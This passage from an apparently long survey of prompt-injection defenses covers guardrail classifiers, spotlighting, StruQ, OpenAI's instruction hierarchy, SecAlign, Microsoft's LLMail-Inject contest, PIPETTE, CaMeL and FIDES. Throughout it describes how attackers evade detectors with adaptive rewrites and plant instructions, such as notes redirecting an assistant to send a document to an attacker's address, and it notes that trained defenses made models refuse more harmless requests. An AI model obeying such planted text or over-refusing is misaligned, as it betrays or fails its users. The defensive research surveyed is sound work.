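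Willison's worry that a detector would itself follow injected instructions has less support. *SoK* (2025), an academic review of guardrails, tested guardrails built from large language models against 203 injections from a public dataset. The injections didn't disrupt the guardrails' basic operation, but the guardrails were "modest at best" at filtering them. Nobody had written these injections to target the guardrails, so a determined attacker might do better. Small classifiers like Prompt Guard can only output a label, so the most an attacker can do is make them output the wrong one.

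### Six detectors under deliberate evasion

These tests mostly used attacks written in advance. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) instead altered attacks to get them past six detectors: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, both Protect AI versions, Meta's Prompt Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, and Vijil's detector. They used 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks.

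The testers used twelve static evasion methods and eight adaptive ones, which revise the prompt in response to the detector's output. They could see confidence scores from the open detectors, but only whether Microsoft's had raised an alarm. They assumed, however, that an attacker could query Microsoft's detector without limit.

An evasion succeeded if the detector labelled the altered prompt as benign. The averages for prompt injections, along with the share that each detector caught before any alteration, were:

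| Detector | Caught unaltered | Evasion, first family | Evasion, second family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 84% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | over 99% | 70% | 3% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 59% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI v1 | 38% | 77% | 95% |
| Vijil | 99% | 88% | 15% |

The detectors' ranking depends heavily on the attack family. Protect AI v2 ranked first of the five against the first family but fourth against the second, while Vijil's detector rose from last to second. A company that chose a detector by its results against only one family could get one that does badly against the other, and an attacker can use both.

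NVIDIA's detector is not in the table because Hackett and colleagues tested it only on jailbreaks. It caught 87% of the unaltered jailbreaks, but those altered with the two families of techniques evaded it 73% and 65% of the time on average.

The first column matters for reading the other two. Protect AI v1, advertised as 99.99% accurate, missed 62% of these injections before anyone had altered them. The study's definition of an evasion seems to include injections that the detector would have missed anyway, so the 77% evasion rate in the first family reflects a smaller drop in detection than it suggests. Vijil's detector had trained on another part of the dataset that supplied the test injections, which probably explains why it did so well on the unaltered ones. Even on this familiar material, it missed most of the altered prompts.

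Averages also make the detectors look more effective than they are, because an attacker who finds the best method has no reason to use the others. The most effective of the twelve methods in the first family got every prompt past every detector.

Even after an altered prompt gets past the detector, the main model still has to understand and obey it. The team checked whether altered prompts still worked, but acknowledged that this needed more rigorous measurement. The percentages therefore show only how often the detector was fooled, and presumably a smaller share of attacks would have gone on to do harm.

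Access to an open detector also helped the testers attack the closed one. When they used scores from Protect AI v2 to plan their attacks on Azure Prompt Shield, seven of the eight methods in the second family worked better on injections, by one to ten percentage points. This suggests that keeping a detector secret does not reliably protect it.

All five authors were at Lancaster University, and four also belonged to Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems and so benefits when other companies' defenses fail tests. Still, they gave the makers early notice, starting in February 2024, and other researchers can check most of the work because it used public prompts and, except for Microsoft's product, detectors that anyone can download. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a much broader group, also got past Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor with adaptive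 attacks.

A less formal test had a similar result. *When the Firewall Fails* (2025), a student's second-hand account from Claremont Graduate University, reports that security staff at the Turkish retailer Trendyol tried 100 injections on Meta's Llama Firewall, which includes Prompt Guard, and that the firewall blocked about half.

### How much of the refusing the guardrail does

When an application with a guardrail refuses a malicious request, the guardrail may have blocked it, or the main model may have refused on its own. Studies usually report total refusals and credit them to the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. They are easy to tell apart because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message instead of passing the request to the model.

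Their main experiment put WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. These were jailbreak attempts, so the results apply to prompt injection only by analogy. There were three conditions:

- The harmful request was in an image. WildGuard never receives images, so it blocked nothing, and every refusal came from the model. The guardrail's share was 0%.
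- The request was in disguised text, and WildGuard read what the attacker had sent. It blocked 28 to 30 requests, and the model refused another 34 to 44. The guardrail's share was 41–45%.
- The request was in disguised text, but the testers showed WildGuard the plain request behind the disguise. It blocked 98, leaving almost nothing for the model to refuse. The guardrail's share was 99%.

The third condition can't happen in a real product, since a defender who could see through the disguise would have no problem to solve. But Zhang and colleagues found that released testing software can produce it by accident, because the software cannot record that the attacker's input differs from the benchmark request. A researcher who follows the standard code may therefore publish a figure that overstates the guardrail's performance.

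Another of their comparisons used harmful requests in images. One model's application refused 100 out of 100 behind a guardrail that can read images and 91 out of 100 behind one that can't. The first guardrail had blocked 99 requests itself, while the second had blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model. Buyers who compared only the totals would miss this difference. If the owner later switched to a less cautious model, the second guardrail would do nothing to make up for it. An email assistant may already lack protection from its model, because models don't learn to refuse requests like "forward the sales figures."

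Other evaluations from 2026 also deal mostly with harmful content. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reran Li and Liu's harmless sentences on newer guardrails, most of which flagged between 0% and 4% of them. The exception was Granite, which flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. These false-alarm rates are much lower than those of the 2024 detectors, but the newer guardrails look for dangerous topics, so they are less likely to react to a word like "ignore" and may also miss a real injection. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrails on harmful content. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced ones, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones.

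*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compared how injection detectors performed on familiar and unfamiliar data, with Protect AI v2 as an outside reference. It concluded that detection depends on the setting, which fits the earlier results from Meta and NVIDIA.

### The case for using one anyway

Meta lists the weaknesses of Prompt Guard, including that it is "not immune to adaptive attacks", and still recommends it. Meta first argues that less motivated attackers tend to reuse well-known tricks, which are easy to detect. Palit and Woods designed their tests around a similar view, citing earlier research that found most attacks on machine-learning systems are primitive. If that holds for prompt injection, a filter that stops only crude attacks could still stop most attacks.

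Meta also argues that an attacker now has to fool two systems with the same text. The elaborate prompts that get past a large model's safety training tend to look strange, which often makes them easier for a small classifier to detect. This argument is plausible for jailbreaks but less convincing for indirect injection, where the attacker may need only a short, ordinary-sounding request.

Guardrail classifiers are cheap to run. Prompt Guard doesn't need specialized hardware, and the smallest version of its successor takes about 19 milliseconds per check. Protect AI says small classifiers are also cheap to retrain, perhaps as often as weekly, so the maker can add new attacks soon after they appear. The main model's maker doesn't need to cooperate in running or retraining them. Long texts can still cause delays. In *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs*, Dropbox says its product teams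 worried about prompts of more than 8,000 characters. Working with Lakera, it cut the average delay on those prompts by a factor of seven. Dropbox was satisfied enough to invest in Lakera, so it is not a neutral source. The security company Check Point bought Lakera in October 2025, and according to MintMCP, Lakera Guard's documentation now calls it Check Point AI Guardrails.

False alarms also matter less if they don't automatically block anything. Meta suggests using Prompt Guard to decide which inputs a security team should look at first, then training it further on examples from the traffic of the company using it. In the million-document illustration, the team could start with the highest scores and stop when it ran out of time. It would learn about repeat attackers and new tricks, though probably after the assistant had read the email.

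## Microsoft and OpenAI's 2024 methods for separating instructions from data

In early 2024, while vendors were selling guardrail classifiers, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley tried to help the main model distinguish its developer's instructions from a stranger's email. Microsoft changed how the email was presented to the model, and OpenAI and Berkeley modified the model itself.

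### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three ways for a developer to mark outside text. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey marked text. Microsoft's published examples all ask for a summary of a document:

- *Delimiting* puts `<<` before the document and `>>` after it.
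- *Datamarking* replaces the spaces with a marker, so a sentence from the sample document becomes `In^this^manner^Cosette^traversed^the^labyrinth^of`.
- *Encoding* converts the whole document to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The sample begins `TyBGb3J0dW5h`, which is "O Fortuna" in base64, and the model has to decode the text as it works.

Delimiters mark only the beginning and end of the document, while the other two forms mark all of it, so a model partway through a long email still has a sign that the text came from outside.

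For the experiment, the Microsoft team generated 1,000 documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. An attack succeeded only if it took over the whole reply, so it failed if the model wrote a normal summary that mentioned the keyword. The team tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on tasks that included summarizing a document and answering questions about it.

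With no defense, the attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo worked roughly 50–60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking lowered the rate to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for questions, while encoding lowered it to 0.0% and 1.8%. Microsoft's headline figure, a fall from over 50% to under 2%, therefore fits encoding better than datamarking on this model. Datamarking did better on the other two models, where the attack rate was 1.0% on GPT-4 for questions and 0% on text-davinci-003 for both tasks.

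Datamarking also did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo perform much worse because the model made mistakes when decoding, while GPT-4 mostly handled the encoded text. Hines and colleagues recommended encoding for the strongest models and datamarking for the rest. They advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the delimiters can forge them.

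They also suggested a new random marker for every request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of guessing it, so five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities. Like a random delimiter, a random marker only helps against forgery.

When the team put a few sample attacks in the system prompt, with the right response to each, the success rate fell below 5%. They distrusted this number because the samples resembled the attacks in the test. The main experiment has a similar weakness, since every document carried a version of the same attack and nobody had revised it to get past spotlighting. Later tests used adaptive attacks, which are revised to get past the defense, and these succeeded over 95% of the time.

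Hines and colleagues admitted that they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting works. Google tried it on its Gemini model, inserting a marker after every eight characters of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. If that explanation is right, the markers work more by disrupting the attack's wording than by showing the model who wrote the text, and they would do little to stop an attack that still works when its wording is broken up.

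Hines and colleagues at Microsoft compared spotlighting to an early fix in telephone networks. Phone companies used to send control signals down the same wire as people's voices, but at different frequencies. That prevented accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. The companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues wanted a separate channel for instructions in language models too, but saw no straightforward way to get one with existing designs.

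### StruQ's two channels

Chen, Piet and colleagues at Berkeley had already tried to build an approximation. In *StruQ*, published in February 2024, a month before the spotlighting paper, they told the same telephone story and proposed that developers submit the prompt and the data separately.

StruQ has two parts. The first is ordinary software that joins the prompt and the data with reserved separators, and deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for one. The second is a model trained to follow instructions only in the prompt. Chen and colleagues thought ordinary instruction training teaches models to obey instructions wherever they appear, so they started from a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't had that training. Some of their training examples were normal, and others had an extra instruction in the data that the model was trained to ignore. For example, if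 the prompt is to decide whether an email is trying to sell something, the model should answer yes or no, even if the email contains an instruction to write something else.

A developer can datamark text for a model they can't modify, while training requires access to the model itself. Once the model is trained, though, the developer doesn't have to garble the input or rely on an explanation of the marks in the prompt. StruQ combines marking with training, since its separators are a kind of delimiter. Unlike Microsoft's method, StruQ trains the model on thousands of examples of what the separators mean, and it uses separators that an attacker can't type.

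Chen and colleagues reported that StruQ kept the success rate of every manual attack they tried below 2%, with little or no loss of utility. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On a Llama model, StruQ cut the success rate of one attack, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack text, from 97% to 9%. Another attack, GCG, uses the target model's internal calculations to search for text that works, and its success rate fell only from 97% to 58%. The team concluded that StruQ was "not yet fully secure".

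### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

StruQ's rule is too strict for a chatbot, which can't ignore everything its user asks. In April 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking instructions by source instead, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. The system prompt has the highest privilege, followed by the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally the outputs of tools, such as web pages and search results.

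The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the system prompt sets up a car salesman bot, the bot should speak Spanish when a user asks it to, but it shouldn't agree to become a gardening helper. Ideally, the model carries on as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction, and refuses only when it can't proceed otherwise.

Wallace and colleagues generated training data for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they had a model write requests like "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split each request into pieces, and put the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. The model being trained learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction had not been there.

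OpenAI created the web browsing data by training one model to plant instructions in search results that misled a second model, rewarding the first when it succeeded. The correct answer in the training data was the one the second model should have given if the results had contained no planted instructions. The team assumed that every instruction in a web page or other tool output conflicts with the user's wishes, so at its lowest level the hierarchy works much like StruQ.

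The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with these examples and compared it with a version that had the same general training without them. The tests covered hand-written injections in web results, machine-generated injections in the outputs of other tools, direct injections, jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt. Training on the hierarchy improved results on all of the main tests, by up to 63%. The largest gain was in protecting the system prompt, which matters less to the owner of an email assistant than preventing injections from making it forward their mail.

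Robustness rose by up to 34% on attacks that OpenAI had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections in tools other than the browser. The model had therefore probably learned more than how to resist the specific attacks it was trained on. It did about as well as the comparison model on general capability tests, but it refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks and more innocent questions about its system prompt.

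Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working, but OpenAI still used the instruction hierarchy in a product, GPT-4o mini. The Berkeley team later described the hierarchy as a generalization of StruQ, which is a fair description of its design. Wallace and colleagues discuss StruQ as related work.

The hierarchy also relies on software outside the model. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model gives more weight to any text with a privileged label, so the surrounding program has to label every piece of text correctly.

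### SecAlign and Meta SecAlign

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who had both worked on StruQ, developed *SecAlign* (2024) with researchers at Meta. SecAlign uses two possible answers to the same poisoned input, one that does what the user asked and one that does what the attacker asked, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. StruQ had trained the model only on the good answer. SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest automated attacks by more than a factor of four compared with StruQ.

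*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applied the idea to larger models meant for agents. It takes an ordinary request with some data and inserts a second request at a random position in the data, so the model is less likely to learn to ignore requests in only one part of a document. The original model writes both the good and the bad answer, so training rewards choosing the right task and changes little about how the model writes. The finished model costs no more to run than the original.

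### What Jia and colleagues found

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), from Duke, Penn State and Berkeley, point out that the StruQ and SecAlign teams had measured security mainly with a single injected request, to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues tested the released models with a wider range of user and attacker tasks.

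Their scores run from 0 to 1. Utility scores measure how well the model does ordinary tasks, and attack scores measure how well it does the attacker's task, so lower attack scores are better. In each cell below, the first number comes from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, and the second from multiple-choice questions.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Utility | Hand-written attack | Automated attack | Automated attack adapted to the defense |
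|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

StruQ reduced the model's utility by about a fifth, and SecAlign by about a quarter. The original teams missed this partly because they compared the answers of the defended and undefended models separately with those of an old OpenAI model, and both won about equally often. When Jia and colleagues had a judge compare the defended models directly with undefended Llama, StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%.

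Both defenses still stopped most of the hand-written attacks in the table. The automated attack requires full access to the model's weights, which an attacker doesn't have for a closed product. Its scores also come from only 50 cases on the language tasks and 25 on the questions. But anyone can download these models, and an attacker willing to spend some time would usually succeed.

OpenAI hadn't released a model both with and without the hierarchy training, so Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with no untrained version for comparison. It kept its utility, at 0.71 and 0.73, but the existing hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75, which is close to complete success. This is a poor result for a deployed defense, but it depends on how the testers arranged the input. The hierarchy can rank two pieces of text only if they arrive in separate messages, and Wallace and colleagues had advised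 developers to separate them.

### Microsoft's public contest

Before Jia and colleagues published their results, Microsoft had invited the public to attack an email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people took part. They made 370,724 submissions in the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, and another 90,916 in a second phase that spring. Many were repeats, and the collection contains 208,095 distinct prompts.

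Contestants wrote emails to a simulated user whose assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3 or GPT-4o mini. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past the defense and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Contestants knew how the defenses worked and learned which of these steps each attempt had completed, but they couldn't see the system prompt, the exact delimiters or the assistant's replies.

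The defenses were spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifier, a language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection, and TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in the model's internal activity after it reads the email. Some levels used all of them at once. In the hardest scenario, the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email. These are the shares of teams that eventually succeeded there against GPT-4o mini:

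| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
| All combined | 16.6% |

More than half of the teams beat spotlighting, even on a model that also had OpenAI's hierarchy training. On Phi-3, spotlighting seemed to do far better, and almost no attacks worked when the input was long. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't understand the marked text, which would also have made it a bad assistant.

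The defenses look better when measured by individual submissions. Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase, about 3,000, succeeded completely. In about 21,400 others, the assistant produced exactly the right message, but a detector had flagged the email. Teams that beat Prompt Shield needed an average of 89 attempts before their first success, and teams that beat the judge needed 506. Making that many attempts would be hard for a person typing emails but much easier for a program.

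For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full combination of defenses on GPT-4o mini. The organizers had changed too many things at once to tell which change was responsible. This phase also drew only about a quarter as many submissions as the first.

The contest emails also worked on models that nobody was attacking at the time. Replayed unchanged, they succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5. Meta SecAlign had allowed fewer than 5% of attacks on AgentDojo. Many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague, and few attacks in the older benchmarks do. Newer OpenAI models did better on a smaller test. Its 500 new attacks, modeled on the contest's, succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

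### OpenAI's second round of training

By 2025, OpenAI had added a developer level to the hierarchy, between the system and the user. In March 2026, its researchers published a new way to train models to follow the hierarchy. Chuan Guo, the paper's first author, also co-wrote SecAlign and Meta SecAlign.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) was designed to stop models from learning shortcuts, such as refusing anything that mentions a password. Trained defenses commonly have this problem, and *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links such shortcuts to false refusals and worse performance on harmless inputs. *IH-Challenge* uses easy tasks that a short program can grade. The model must follow a rule, such as replying in a certain format or keeping a PIN secret, despite a lower-ranked message meant to make it break that rule. The tasks also include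 harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing one counts as a failure.

During training, an attacking model wrote the lower-ranked messages. It tried each message on the current version of the model being trained and revised the message, so the attacks became harder as that model improved. In 2024, OpenAI's attacking model had practiced only on the original version of the model.

After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, though those attacks were static. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, its score rose only from 88% to 91%. The model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

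OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. For each combination of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. They beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task against it. Adding a second check on the model's output lowered the rate to 7.1%. These are good results against motivated people, but the tasks were of the same kind as those in training, and none involved an agent with an inbox. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the retrained one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising during training.

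### Does training on more attacks make agents easier to hijack?

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, on the security news site Help Net Security, that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks ended up easier to hijack. The underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower claim.

He and colleagues used two automated tools to collect successful attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. The team trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. At worst, attacks succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other. Both copies were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that training made an agent worse than leaving it alone.

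The test had only 40 tasks, as Zorz notes, so those percentages mean 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The team repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, for four setups in all. The larger collection also did worse in two of the other three setups, but only by one task and two tasks, and it did better by one task in the last. Chance could easily account for differences that small.

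He and his colleagues think the larger collection contained too many rewordings of the same few strategies. They built a third tool, PIPETTE, that earns a reward for finding a strategy it hasn't used before. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools, and training on them gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four setups. So a bigger collection can produce a better defense if its attacks are varied enough, although the tools also differed in other ways that could have affected the result.

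The complete PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check whether outside text contains an instruction, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. The study compares it with earlier defenses under an adaptive attack that allows up to 248 attempts per task:

| Model | Before PIPETTE | Earlier trained defense | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
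| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | built into the model | 10.0% |

SecOPD is a 2026 method from a team that again included Chen and Wagner. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to follow the instruction hierarchy, but the attack still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. Spotlighting also did badly, even against static attacks. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered their average success rate only from 33.3% to 29.1%, though the test by He and colleagues used delimiters, the form Microsoft had advised against.

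The results for PIPETTE come from its designers, who tested it against fairly weak attacks. A small 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks without any instructions specific to PIPETTE, and He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

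## Capability and information-flow designs of 2025

Training made a model less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's email but did not guarantee that it would ignore them. In March 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built on Willison's dual-LLM pattern with CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which kept his two models and fixed a flaw he had missed.

### The wrong address for Bob

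Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the CaMeL team's example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document and email it to Bob. The quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the two details, which the controller stores as variables.

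Suppose an attacker has put an instruction in the notes for any AI reading them to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model may well follow it. If it does, the controller stores the attacker's address, and the privileged model issues a request to send the document to whatever address is in that variable. The attacker receives the document even though every step of the plan was the one the user wanted.

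A program's *control flow* is the steps it takes and their order, and its *data flow* is the values that pass between those steps. Willison's pattern protects the control flow but not the data flow. Parameterized queries have a similar limit, since they stop a username from being run as a command but can't stop a visitor from typing somebody else's username.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL's privileged model also sees only the user's request, but it writes a program for the whole job before any tool runs. The program is in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well. The restrictions exclude features such as open-ended loops, according to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, which describes an extension of CaMeL. For Bob's document, the program might look roughly like this:

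```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_quarantined_model("Which document does Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An *interpreter*, ordinary software that the CaMeL team wrote, runs the program one step at a time. It calls the tools, and calls the quarantined model whenever the program needs something from the notes.

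The interpreter also attaches a tag, which the team calls a *capability*, to every value. The tag records where the value came from and who may read it. Tags follow the data, so `address` inherits the tag on `notes`, and anything the program later makes from `address` inherits it too.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, which Nikolaou and colleagues describe as a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. A simple set of policies might always let the assistant read notes but let it send email only to trusted recipients. Bob's supposed address came from a file that other people can edit, so CaMeL can stop and ask for approval unless the address matches one the user already trusts. A stricter policy could also check who may read the document, and the attacker's address would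 fail that check if only the user and Bob may read it.

An attacker can still fool the quarantined model but can't change the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anything opened the notes. The attacker also can't use persuasive text to get an exception to a policy, because no language model takes part in the check. This makes CaMeL a deterministic defense against the attacks its policies cover.

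The design may also help with privacy. Finding an address in some notes is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company running the larger model would then see the user's request but not the notes.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't rely on adding more AI. The security writer Bruce Schneier said in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) that it seemed like "an important advance". Schmidt Sciences, a funder of Florian Tramèr's work at ETH Zurich, went further in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* (2025) and credited CaMeL with resisting nearly all known exploits, though that is true only of the kinds of attack it was built for.

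### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

Narisetty and colleagues report the CaMeL team's results with OpenAI's o3 model. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within the scope of the design succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. A company adopting CaMeL could therefore expect its agent to complete about a twelfth fewer tasks and its models to cost nearly three times as much to run. The company would also have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter.

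The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is still not solved. Somebody has to write the security policies and keep them up to date. For an office assistant, these policies specify which sources each tool may trust and who may receive each kind of data. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admitted that he still hadn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions. He was "deeply nervous" about ordinary users having to think about security policies.

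Users also get tired of approving things. Willison raised this problem in 2023, and CaMeL reduces it without eliminating it. In Bob's case, the user sees an unfamiliar address and has to decide whether it's Bob's. Someone who asked the assistant to look up the address may not know.

Some requests make frequent approvals hard to avoid. One example, from Narisetty and colleagues, is reading an email and adding the meeting to the calendar if the email is a meeting request. Here the user wants a stranger's text to affect what the assistant does. CaMeL handles this by prompting the user for approval. Narisetty and colleagues consider this kind of task the deepest open problem for defenses that work outside the model.

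CaMeL can also leak information through *side channels*, which reveal private data indirectly. For example, a program might send a colleague a routine message only if a salary in a private file is above $100,000. The message doesn't contain the salary, and its capabilities may permit it to be sent, but a colleague who knows how the program works learns something about the salary from whether the message arrives. The CaMeL team demonstrated two leaks in its own system, one through indirect dependencies like this and one through errors that an attacker can trigger. It also discussed a leak through timing, which its implementation reduces.

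The CaMeL team deliberately excluded attacks that only produce text. If a poisoned document makes the quarantined model write a misleading summary, CaMeL will display it. Nikolaou and colleagues also criticize CaMeL for checking each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long job can use many model calls before a policy blocks its last step.

### FIDES, where the model plans as it goes

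In May 2025, two months after CaMeL, a Microsoft team introduced FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that FIDES, like CaMeL, implements the dual-LLM pattern. But FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model calls a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) protect this process by labelling data and restricting where it may go. An *integrity* label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both is untrusted. A *confidentiality* label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a report that draws on both.

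Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. Under one basic policy, the agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice. Under another, it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy wouldn't prevent an injection, but a hijacked agent could only send the sales figures to people who could already see them.

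These policies would make an ordinary agent nearly useless for many jobs. The software can't detect which parts of the input a model used, so it has to treat the output as depending on all of it. After the agent reads one outside email, all of its later decisions count as untrusted, so it can't send anything.

FIDES gets around this with variables, but it hides less from the model than Willison's design. It puts data in a variable only if reading the data would change the label on the conversation. If the mail system can verify an email's date, for example, the model may read the date while the body stays hidden.

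FIDES also has a partial answer to the meeting-request problem. Suppose the user asks the agent to look through three recent emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides them in a variable.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether they include a meeting request, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer, which is yes.
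4. It asks the quarantined model to put the date, time and participants into another variable, which it doesn't read.
5. It calls the calendar tool with that variable.

If the planning model sees only a yes-or-no answer about a stranger's email, the email can influence only one bit of what the model reads, which is far too little to hold an instruction. FIDES uses labels that rank a yes-or-no answer below a choice from a list, and a choice from a list below free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted "yes" but block an untrusted sentence. Willison had made an exception for fixed categories in 2023, and Costa and colleagues turned it into a rule that software can check automatically. They left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo experiments because most of the tasks didn't need them.

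The experiments used GPT-4o and a strong static attack from AgentDojo. The utility figures below were measured without an attack and averaged over the benchmark's four settings. The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
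| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks provide the guarantee, and the variables recover some of the utility lost to the checks. Microsoft emphasizes that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A company with no defense would care more about the drop in task completion from 84% to 50%. That looks much worse than CaMeL's loss, but CaMeL was tested with a stronger model and different policies.

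A stronger model helped FIDES too. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points, and its utility on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. GPT-4o had often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which FIDES is supposed to prevent.

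The zero in the table partly reflects the test setup. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a mistakenly trusted field. A company labelling its own data won't know in advance where attacks will appear. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Some of the attacks that Costa and colleagues excluded had achieved their goal in ways the policies allow, such as posting a Slack message with no link or private data.

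FIDES doesn't close the side channel in the salary example either. To close it, the system would have to block almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read something private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

### Progent, which checks the tool calls of an existing agent

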